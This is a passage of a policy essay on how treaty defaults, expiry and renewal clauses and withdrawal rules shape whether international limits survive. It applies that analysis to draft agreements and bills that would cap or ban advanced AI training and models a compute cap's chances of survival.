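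In most of the questions, an option attracted more students when it was the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pattern in two equations:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share under neutral wording

share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its share under neutral wording

If half the students would choose an option under neutral wording, about 59 per cent would choose it when it is presented as the status quo. The share would rise from 10 to 25 per cent for an unpopular option, but only from 80 to 83 per cent for a popular one. The bias was also weaker when students had stronger preferences.

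In another question, closer to a government decision, students played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and local farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. The earlier allocation influenced them, but a difference of 200,000 acre-feet in that allocation changed their average choice by only about 50,000.

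*Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original questions in two preregistered experiments with just over 300 Americans each. The bias appeared clearly in three of the four.

In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company's retirement savings plan. Employees had to sign up to join until April 1998, when the company began enrolling new employees automatically, at 3 per cent of pay, unless they opted out. After similar lengths of service, 86 per cent of these new employees took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change.

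In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with about 74,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to shift an even split to roughly 75 to 25. This estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed more than 200 studies of "nudges", a broader group of changes to how choices are presented. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The evidence was inconclusive for the category that included defaults. That category also included weaker techniques, so the correction doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

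The effects of defaults can also shrink with time. In 2024 James Choi and colleagues studied nine American retirement plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income, partly because many employees changed jobs and withdrew their money. A treaty also lasts long enough for a slow government to act eventually, but if the government can object only during a few months every five years, even a short delay can commit it to another five years.

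Applying these results to treaties raises another problem. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, doing nothing preserved the existing arrangement, but under an expire-unless-renewed clause, doing nothing ends it. An official attached to existing rules would renew the limit, while one who avoids taking action would let it lapse.

The students' equations give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that each of ten governments would refuse to continue a limit with probability 0.1 if asked neutrally. If continuing is the status quo, that probability falls to 0.083, and the chance that all ten agree and the limit survives a review is 0.917¹⁰, or about 0.42. If ending the limit is the status quo, the probability of refusal rises to 0.253, and the limit's chance of survival is about 0.05.

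If governments are biased towards inaction, the limit has a 0.42 chance of lasting under tacit renewal but only 0.05 under renewal by consensus. If they are biased towards existing rules, the chance is 0.42 under both clauses. The WTO's members renewed their ban on duties ten times by consensus, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards inaction. The new employees Madrian and Shea studied, who had no existing savings plan at the company, do seem to have been biased towards inaction.

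### Opting in and out of the World Court

The law professor Jean Galbraith looked for similar effects in treaties. Many treaties let one party take another to the International Court of Justice over disputes about the treaty. Some of them let governments opt out of the court's jurisdiction, while others require governments to opt in. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues that this framing matters "powerfully", in ways that rational choice theory does not predict. van Aaken (2014), in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, reports the acceptance rates.

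| What the treaty provides | If a government says nothing | Share accepting jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction, with an implied right to refuse it | it is bound | 95% |
| Jurisdiction, with an explicit opt-out | it is bound | 80% |
| No jurisdiction without an explicit opt-in | it is not bound | 5% on average |

The UN climate convention has an opt-in clause. Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* notes that only the Netherlands had used the clause, although nearly every country belongs to the convention.

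The gap of 75 percentage points between opt-out and opt-in is about twice the one at Madrian and Shea's company. But the company changed its rule for everyone hired after a certain date, while negotiators choose a treaty's wording to suit the negotiating governments. If many of those governments distrust the court, the negotiators are more likely to write an opt-in clause, and few governments will then use it. The low acceptance rate would partly reflect distrust that predated the clause.

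Opting in can also require separate approval from a parliament, whereas jurisdiction under an opt-out clause comes with the treaty. And most governments never expect anyone to sue them under a particular treaty, so they have little reason to send a notice opting in or out. This is rational, but the default still has real influence over commitments that seem unlikely to matter much.

The default can't explain the gap between 95 and 80 per cent, because silence binds a government in both cases. Mentioning the opt-out may remind governments to use it, or negotiators may mention it only when they know some governments will want it. During the Cold War the Soviet bloc routinely refused the court's jurisdiction whether or not the treaty mentioned the opt-out, so governments with firm objections were evidently able to act on them.

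Human rights treaties also show that uptake can vary while the default stays the same. Some treaties let individuals complain to a UN committee if their government has made a declaration under a clause in the main text. Others put the same option in a separate optional protocol. About two-thirds of the parties to the main treaty on civil and political rights have joined its complaints protocol, while only about a third of the parties to the racial discrimination convention have made the equivalent declaration. Galbraith found this pattern more generally and, according to van Aaken, attributes it to salience, since a separate document is easier to notice. A separate protocol also gives campaigners something to ask a parliament to ratify. So governments may make little use of opt-in clauses partly because the clauses are obscure.

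Governments do opt in when they see a reason to. More than 70 of the UN's 193 members have accepted the World Court's general jurisdiction, which also requires a declaration. By 2016, 44 of the 164 countries that had ratified the law of the sea convention had chosen a court or tribunal for future disputes. The convention treats the others as having accepted arbitration. But a government that chooses a court still ends up in arbitration if its opponent has chosen differently, so governments lose little by not choosing.

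Galbraith's figures are good evidence that governments often leave a default alone when little seems to depend on it, but weak evidence of how many would do so if a clause blocked something they badly wanted to do.

### How often governments leave

Governments rarely leave treaties. Laurence Helfer, an American international lawyer, counted about 1,550 denunciations and withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from some 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the UN. That is about 26 a year, and fewer than one for every three treaties, even though each treaty had several parties that could have left.

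Governments choose which treaties to join, and they often join ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Many then have no reason to leave, so the low number of withdrawals does not by itself show inertia.

In a 2019 study of 493 international organisations, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. A government was more likely to leave if its foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if other members had already left. This suggests that governments respond to changes in their interests, but the study cannot show how many of those that stayed would have left if they had checked whether membership still suited them.

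The United States began such a check in February 2025, when President Trump ordered a review of all the international organisations and treaties it belonged to. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations, most of which the country had stayed in throughout his first term. His views may have hardened, but some memberships had probably lasted because nobody senior had examined them, as with India's investment treaties before 2011.

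*The Breakdown of International Treaties* argues that treaties have often proved fragile when they began with overwhelming consensus and sturdy when they emerged from intense disagreement. One possible reason is that a contested treaty already has organised supporters who had to fight for it. How strongly supporters would defend a limit may therefore be a better guide to its future than how many governments favour it.

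### Causes that need no bias

A limit can outlast its support even if every government pays attention and reasons well. Before 1995, the losing government in a trade dispute could block the ruling, because members had to adopt it by consensus. The WTO reversed the rule, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have never rejected a ruling this way, and the winner's power to block rejection is enough to explain that without any psychological bias toward the default.

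The WTO kept the older rule for appointing judges to its appeals body. The United States blocked appointments from 2017, and the body shrank as judges' terms ended until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear new cases. American officials were well aware that the defaults let them stop the body by refusing to appoint judges, but did not let them block a ruling against the United States by refusing to adopt it.

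The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto players* for those who must agree to a change before it can happen. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes they will all accept. They include bodies inside each country, such as the US Senate, which would have to approve any replacement for New START.

Control of the agenda matters too. The Commission, for example, can withhold a proposal to end the EU's asset freeze. A default also affects the deals people make to avoid it. In Oregon, school boards proposed budgets to local voters, and if the voters refused, spending reverted to a level fixed by law. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found that boards obtained more money where that level was too low to keep the schools open. The default influenced voters because they disliked it, so its effect did not require a bias towards it.

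Ending a limit by vote also requires someone to organise a majority. Suppose 20 governments would each gain 1 unit of benefit from ending a limit, but organising the majority would take one government effort equal to 5 units. Together they would gain 20 units, but no government would gain enough to justify doing the work alone. If they cannot agree to share the work, the limit stays in force. The same problem can prevent governments from renewing an expiring limit, so it makes the default outcome more likely in either case.

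A rule can also give people a stake in keeping it. Chemical companies that invested in substitutes for ozone-depleting gases gained a reason to defend the ozone treaty. Inspectors and treaty secretariat staff depend on a limit for their jobs. Someone who would have opposed the limit at the start may later lose money if it ends.

A calendar reminder would prevent forgetting, but it would not lower a voting threshold or remove these interests. Inattention therefore does not explain why a limit survives a well-publicised review that most members wanted to use to end it.

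### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper showed in 2016 that attentive governments can get stuck with a policy for another reason. In their model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies as conditions change. The current policy stays in force until both agree to switch, so each has to consider how today's choice will affect its bargaining position later.

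A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. At each review, two governments decide whether a limit will apply until the next one. The limit's general benefit during that period, θ, is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1. The more cautious government gains θ + 0.3 from the limit, and the other gains θ − 0.3. Both know θ when they decide, and each new value is independent of the last. Both value a gain at the next review at 0.9 times the same gain now.

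If the two governments considered only the current period, the cautious one would want the limit whenever θ was above −0.3, and the other whenever θ was above 0.3. In 70 per cent of reviews, they would agree on whether the limit should apply.

But if the cautious government agrees to lift the limit, it will need the other's consent to restore it. It will therefore keep the limit at some values of θ where it would, for now, prefer not to have it. The less cautious government will likewise refuse a limit that it wants now, because it may be unable to end it later. The new cutoffs are −k and k: the cautious government agrees to end the limit only when θ is below −k, and the other agrees to introduce it only when θ is above k.

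The inherited default makes a difference at the next review only if θ falls between the cutoffs, which happens with probability k. In those cases, having the limit as the default is worth k on average to the cautious government, including its effect on later reviews. The expected advantage is therefore k × k, and the cutoff has to satisfy

k = 0.3 + 0.9k².

No value of k between 0 and 1 satisfies this, because the right-hand side is always larger. Each government's caution about the future makes the other more cautious, until neither will agree to a change under any conditions. A limit in force at the start stays in force forever, and a limit that is not in force then never takes effect. If the two governments considered only the present, they would agree in seven reviews out of ten.

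With a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.3, gridlock is still possible, but so is an outcome in which the governments make changes, with k at about 0.26. Dziuda and Loeper show more generally that an inherited default worsens the players' conflict and makes their decisions less responsive to events. Even players with similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

Dziuda and Loeper also find that a sunset clause, which returns to the same default at every review, can make both sides better off. Suppose the limit in the example ends at each review unless both governments renew it, and they can reintroduce it just as easily later. Their choice at one review no longer affects the default at the next, so they can decide on present conditions alone. The limit then applies in 35 per cent of periods. On average, the cautious government gains 0.33 per period and the other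 gains 0.12. Under a permanent limit, the cautious government would gain 0.30 and the other would lose 0.30.

So even the government that likes the limit more does slightly better when it expires. This result depends heavily on how easily the two governments can restore a limit after a lapse. New START's parties would need a new treaty, and the WTO's members have still not restored their ban. If a lapse lets somebody do lasting damage, a cautious government may reasonably prefer gridlock. The example also leaves out withdrawal, which would let either government escape the limit without the other's consent.

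The model helps explain why a government might use a reverse veto to keep a measure it has doubts about, since it may be unable to restore the measure later. The Iran snapback reduced that risk, which must have made it easier for Western governments to grant sanctions relief in 2015.

### Would a foreign ministry forget?

Experiments on students or savers may not apply to treaties, because foreign ministries employ lawyers to track deadlines. Governments certainly notice some defaults. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer cites a UN review published in 1985 that records "vociferous objections" to one suggestion from the UN Secretariat, which would have made certain treaties binding on every state that neither voted against them nor sent a notice opting out. The governments that objected understood that silence would bind them, though some may also have doubted that they could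 keep track of every treaty.

Governments also act against a default when the stakes rise. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no end date, so a party remains bound unless it gives six months' notice to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the option of using mines.

Governments do worse on matters that look minor or remote. Under the general law of treaties, a government accepts another government's reservation, an attempt to exclude part of a treaty, if it does not object within 12 months. Van Aaken notes that objections are uncommon and that small, poor countries may lack the staff to examine every reservation. Van Aaken also cites Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett's finding that governments tended to ignore the risk of investment claims until they faced one themselves.

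Van Aaken describes how discussion, dissent and independent experts can correct individual mistakes in group decisions, while other group habits can make them worse. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real organisations than in their experiments, because officials may have defended the existing policy in public or may not notice that they have a choice. Their expectation is plausible for a treaty nobody has discussed for years, but less so for one the cabinet argues about every month.

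The objection therefore seems right about limits on things governments badly want, and only partly right about limits on things they care less about. No study has compared governments facing the same strongly unwelcome limit under randomly assigned end clauses, so any estimate of how many unwilling governments would stay silent is partly guesswork. For such a limit, one in ten is a more believable guess than half. In the ten-party example, if one in ten stayed silent, tacit renewal would give a popular limit a 0.39 chance of surviving a review, compared with 0.60 if half did. That is only slightly more than the 0.35 chance it would have if every opponent objected.

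## What drafts of an AI agreement say about their own end

Governments have not yet agreed to limit AI development, so they have not had to decide how a limit should end. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these agreements restricts what a company may build.

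The two governments announced the talks after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November, but neither side seems to have reported that it took place. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. The talks are therefore not specifically about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which most of the drafts below would ban or postpone.

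The military understanding dates from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made it public in a television interview, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting mentions it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. An unwritten understanding has no end date or notice period, so either president could drop it without telling the other.

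Two newer initiatives are still only requests. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester" accord on AI. The plan is not meant to stop development, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked member states for a framework on AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi were due to meet again within days of 3 December, for the fourth time this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

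Researchers and campaigners have written the detailed proposals, and they disagree about almost every part of the ending.

### Unlimited duration and a costly exit

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban ASI and the large training runs that might lead to it, and a new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and admit they are not well versed in international law.

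The treaty has unlimited duration under Article XV. A party may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same formula as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a departing government must spend those 12 months helping the agency certify that the country will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Those 16 chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the government would lose practically every AI data centre on its territory.

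A party that left the agreement could still face enforcement. If credible evidence showed that it was working towards ASI, the remaining parties could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against it.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after expelling the inspectors, and it kept its nuclear facilities. Requiring a departing state to surrender its chips looks designed to prevent a repeat. But a government that wanted to leave in order to build advanced AI would need those chips, so it would have little reason to follow the procedure. It would do better to keep them and break the treaty, or to announce that it was leaving and refuse to hand them over. The outcome would then depend on what the other parties were prepared to do.

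The draft treaty can legally keep a state exposed to its provisions after withdrawal. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty has no further obligations under it unless the treaty provides otherwise, as this draft does. The draft's provision resembles the survival clauses in investment treaties, except that it never expires. The drafters also want the parties to stop ASI development in countries that never joined. The legal case for that is much weaker, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it.

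Article XV does not provide for a vote to end the treaty, but under general treaty law the parties could still end it if all of them agreed. The drafters' notes mention two other ways treaties of unlimited duration have ended. A new treaty can replace the old one, as when the agreement that founded the WTO absorbed the 1947 trade agreement (GATT). A party's departure can also leave a treaty with no effect. For example, the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the limits.

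The treaty's preamble refers to preventing ASI "under present conditions", which suggests that the drafters could imagine lifting the ban one day. Article XV contains no test for whether those conditions have changed and assigns no one to decide.

### Changing the cap without ending the treaty

The main limit in the book's treaty is a cap of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) on any run to train an AI system. Finke points out that raising such a cap far enough would have the same effect as ending the agreement. The power to change the cap may therefore matter more than the duration clause.

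That power would belong to a 15-member Executive Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected governments. The agency's technical staff would propose a change, and the council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus. If it failed, a majority of the members present and voting could adopt the change, and the permanent members would have no veto. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended and all voted, six governments could change the cap for the whole world.

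The agency's director-general, acting alone, could also change the cap when delay would pose a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so these changes expire by default even though the cap itself has no expiry date.

The council would need a two-thirds majority to exempt particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, so raising the cap for everyone would be easier than letting one medical project exceed it. The power to change the cap was probably meant for lowering it as AI methods improved, but the article on training lets the agency "modify" the thresholds in either direction. Raising the cap would not lift the separate ban on ASI.

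Smaller runs have the opposite default. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it in advance, and the run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, so the rule would protect developers only from accidental delays.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a closely related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It uses the same two thresholds but gives control to a council that begins with only the United States and China. They argue that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to approve a change. If both must agree, however, either could block any relaxation, a reverse veto like the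 one the United States held over sanctions on Iraq.

The MIRI version seems much easier for the two leading countries to accept. Under the book's treaty they would have two of 15 votes, so other governments could outvote them both on a technology in which they lead. The MIRI version gives other countries less reason to join, although Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of them.

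A draft treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023 also centred on a cap, banning AI development above an agreed amount of computing power. Scher and colleagues explain that AI systems trained with a given amount of computing become more capable over time, because algorithms and data improve. Any such cap, if left unchanged, would therefore gradually permit more dangerous systems, whereas the WTO's duty ban, at least on the broad reading, covered more trade as business moved online. Even under a treaty with no end date, supporters of an AI limit would have to win votes just to keep it as strict as it was.

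### Five years and then a decision

Under Finke's recommendation, by contrast, the agreement would end by default after five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose *relaxation conditions*, tests that AI developers or governments must meet before the limits loosen. The conditions would have to cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties accepted them, the agreement would move to a second phase. If they couldn't agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the first phase by two years or end the agreement.

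Finke borrowed the idea of postponing the difficult decisions from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on binding cuts. AI advances faster than ozone depletion, so the restrictions in Finke's proposal would apply from the start and only the terms for lifting them would be settled later.

The proposal does not explain what would happen if the parties neither accepted conditions nor agreed to extend or terminate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar gap, and lawyers disagreed about what would happen to the treaty if its conference deadlocked. Finke begins by saying that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so expiry is the more natural reading. On that reading, a government that wanted the limits gone would only have to reject every condition and every extension.

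A large group could easily include such a government. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign, which makes 33 parties, and the basic version needs all of them to agree on the conditions. Finke's alternative is to name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. That would remove most of the vetoes, though the United States and China would presumably both insist on joining it.

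Any party could also leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed expansion of an existing site took about four. A member that had to give four months' notice could therefore still leave in time to stay ahead of that country. According to a study Finke cites, roughly seven in ten of 86 international agreements have longer notice periods.

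Finke's notice period is short so that a departing country can start building again before an outsider overtakes it, while the book's is long so that the agency has time to make sure the departing country can't build anything. Finke's choice makes sense if some capable countries stay outside, but it also lets a member use an outsider's progress, or a rumour of it, as an excuse to leave.

Without a capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That precedent supports only a temporary lock. The treaty held its five naval powers until the end of 1936, but any one of them could end it for everyone from then on by giving two years' notice. Japan gave that notice in December 1934. (Finke's summary of the treaty has the dates wrong, placing Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period.)

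Finke proposes that a new body set the conditions, because none of the older treaties Finke surveyed offered a test of success to copy. The sample is small and leaves out the Antarctic mining ban, which has a condition for lifting it. But the broad finding is convincing, because governments usually find it much easier to tell whether they want to leave a treaty than to define when a danger has passed.

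### Limits that wait for a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because it is a public appeal, it has no voting rules, but the ban it describes would continue by default, and both conditions would be hard to measure. A government could dispute how many scientists make a consensus, or which country's public has to approve.

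The MIRI researchers also tie the end of their halt to safety. They want to delay ASI for as long as it takes to solve the main problems of keeping it under human control, "potentially decades". According to Finke, the conditions they suggest include an established consensus that the methods for controlling ASI work, strong safeguards against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously.

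These conditions partly answer Finke's main criticism of a treaty with no relaxation condition, which is that it could continue after the danger had gone. The book's duration clause sets no such conditions. The MIRI researchers would presumably reply that ending the treaty too late is a far smaller mistake than ending it too early. They think that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. That is a good reason for making the limit hard to end, but it is still necessary to settle who decides when the problem has been solved.

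Conditions for ending the limits can also give someone a new veto. Finke warns that if the global project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

A precise test would be easier to apply but might be wrong. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. An agreement that loosened its limits after the first trial would have loosened them for a system that failed the second. If the test counted accidents instead, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose.

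The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would take effect without halting AI development. Developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits overseen by an international network of government AI safety institutes, and the network could pause development only if it found the risks unacceptable. If the institutes disagreed or were slow to decide, the audited work would presumably continue.

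The table compares the five proposals that describe how a limit would continue, loosen or begin.

| Proposal | If nobody acts | What can change that | Who judges the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty published with the book | the ban continues, without an end date | all parties can end it; a council majority can change the cap; one party can leave on 12 months' notice | no conditions in the duration clause, so no judge |
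| Scher and colleagues | the halt continues until ASI can be built safely | the council, at first the United States and China, can change the thresholds | presumably the council |
| Finke | the agreement ends after five years | the parties accept conditions or add two years; one party can leave on four months' notice | a new organisation proposes them, the parties accept them, and the organisation checks whether they are met |
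| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | development continues, with audits | the institutes order a pause | the network of institutes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | the ban continues | scientific consensus and public support | nobody named |

Once the parties had agreed on the conditions for loosening the limits, Finke's proposed organisation would determine whether they had been met. This comes closest to the power that the whaling Commission never gave its scientists. The proposal leaves open whether the limits would then loosen automatically or the parties would have to vote again. If they had to vote, meeting the conditions might change as little as the scientists' approved catch formula did in 1994.

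### A ban and a pause in one American bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, combines a permanent limit with a temporary one. It would ban superintelligence outright and separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

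The ban is "permanent" only in the sense that it has no end date, and a later Congress could repeal it. The pause would end once the government had done its own work, a much clearer condition than scientific consensus. Unusually, the pause would continue if the government did nothing, so a president who disliked the law would prolong it by refusing to staff the agency. The AI companies would therefore have a strong interest in getting the agency running quickly, and perhaps in getting it to adopt weak rules.

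The boundary between the bill's pause and its ban is not entirely clear. One of the bill's definitions of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and people could disagree about whether leading models already meet that test. If they do, much of what the bill seems to pause would be banned, and no agency rules could lift the ban.

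Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his ideas for legislation include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Each waiting period would end automatically. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, told a reporter that the periods were "too fast".

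Amodei also wants an agreement with China, which Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* describes as a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves, modelled on the SALT treaties. The first SALT limits on offensive weapons outlasted their five-year term only because both governments chose to keep to them.

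## How each design would work for a limit on AI training

The drafts differ in both what they restrict and how they end, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the end clause. Suppose instead that the United States and China lead an agreement whose only rule is that nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a single AI model. The cap is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. The rule covers only training, so companies can keep buying chips to run existing models. The first term is five years, and either leading power can withdraw on six months' notice.

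### The last year before an expiry date

If the cap expires unless both governments renew it, and each has a 0.9 chance of wanting to, the probability of one renewal is 0.81. The probability of three in a row is 0.81³, or 0.53. Three renewals would extend the cap to 20 years, which may still be too short for the MIRI researchers, who want a halt that could last decades.

Finke points out that developers who expected the cap to lapse could also use the time before expiry to prepare for a burst of development. A company could order chips and build data centres, explain them by the demand for its existing models, and start an enormous training run the day after expiry. Inspectors checking for illegal training would find nothing wrong with these preparations, which would probably start by the fifth year because large data centres take months to build.

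The jump could be large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would make it roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030. Developers under a cap would presumably buy fewer chips than that trend implies, but even a tenth of the growth would allow a 300-fold jump. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that an "overhang" of unused hardware and better algorithms could make progress after a pause faster and riskier than steady progress would have been.

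Each government would also have to guess what the other's new data centres were for. Suppose each can either wait for the renewal talks or prepare to start training immediately if the talks fail. If both wait, each gains 10. A government that prepares while the other waits gains 8, because the preparations are costly and put the talks at risk. A government that waits while the other prepares loses 20, and if both prepare, each gets 0. With these invented numbers, a government does better by waiting only if it is at least 91 per cent sure the other is waiting. If it were 90 per cent sure, it would prepare, even though both governments do best when both wait.

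The figure of 0.53 is probably too high because it leaves out how each government's fear affects the other. Holding the renewal decision two years before expiry would help, because most of the stockpiling would happen after the decision.

Finke also expects the expiry date to become a focus for lobbying. Both sides could organise around it, but the cap's supporters would have to win in both Washington and Beijing, while its opponents would have to win in only one. A company that had stockpiled chips in the hope of expiry would lose money every month they sat underused, which would give it another reason to lobby.

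### Who would take the blame for objecting?

If the cap renews every five years unless a government objects, a government can end it only by objecting openly. When talks over an expiring limit fail, each side can blame the other, as the United States and Brazil did over digital customs duties. But if one government formally objected and an AI disaster followed, everyone would know which government had ended the cap. Requiring objections six months before the deadline would also give the rival six months' warning.

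That would probably restrain a government with a weak reason to object, such as complaints from its AI companies, but it would do much less to restrain one that expected a large gain. Finke assumes that reputation would be the main thing holding the great powers to an agreement, and adds that it matters most if countries with and without advanced AI still benefit from trading with each other. A government that expected to pull far ahead of everyone might not care much about its trading partners' opinion, and Japan left the whaling commission for a far smaller gain.

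If half of the unwilling governments stayed silent, the cap would have a 0.74 probability of surviving three renewals. If one in ten did, which is a more believable guess, the probability would be 0.57, barely higher than under the expiry clause.

Automatic renewal can also hide opposition. A government that wanted to exceed the cap but did not want to be blamed for ending the agreement could let it renew and train a larger model in secret. It could also cheat under an expiry clause, but it would first have to explicitly renew a promise it meant to break, and some officials might refuse.

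### A vote that either power can ignore

Now suppose the cap has no end date and stops only when a majority votes to end it. If the United States and China are the only voters, a majority means both of them, so either can keep the cap in force. The chance that both want to end it at the same five-yearly review is 0.01, so the cap has a 0.97 chance of surviving three reviews.

That figure holds only if neither power leaves. If an unwilling power withdraws instead of trying to win the vote, the other is unlikely to stay capped alone, and the probability falls back to 0.53.

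| Clause | Who can end the cap in practice | Survives three five-yearly decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expires unless both renew | either power | 0.53 |
| Renews unless one objects, one in ten unwilling governments silent | either power | 0.57 |
| Renews unless one objects, half of unwilling governments silent | either power | 0.74 |
| Ends only if both vote to end it, no withdrawal | both together | 0.97 |
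| Ends only if both vote to end it, unwilling power withdraws | either power | 0.53 |

Adding voters changes little. With the 33 parties that Finke assumes, 17 governments could vote to end the cap against the wishes of both leading powers, but those two could agree to keep the cap between themselves. If the others voted to keep a cap that both powers wanted to drop, the two could leave the treaty, as in the ten-party example.

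Having no expiry date still has some value, because it avoids a rush in the fifth year and makes a power that wants to leave choose when to do so and defend that choice. The vote's further value depends on the consequences of leaving. MIRI expects other governments to try to sabotage a state that rushes to build superintelligence. But it accepts that those governments might abandon the agreement and race too if they had their own hardware and doubted that they could stop the project.

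### The same number, a weaker limit

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a cap even if it stayed in force, which the analysis above does not take into account. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, then after five years a given amount of computing could train a model that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times as much at the start.

A legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve as much as one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the starting year's efficiency, roughly 60 times what DeepSeek-R1 used. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, the parties would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That is below the level at which training would start to be monitored under the MIRI draft.

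The rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated improvement by a factor of two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and estimated a factor of about six a year, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Loosening of an unchanged cap after five years |
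|---|---|
| twofold | 32 times |
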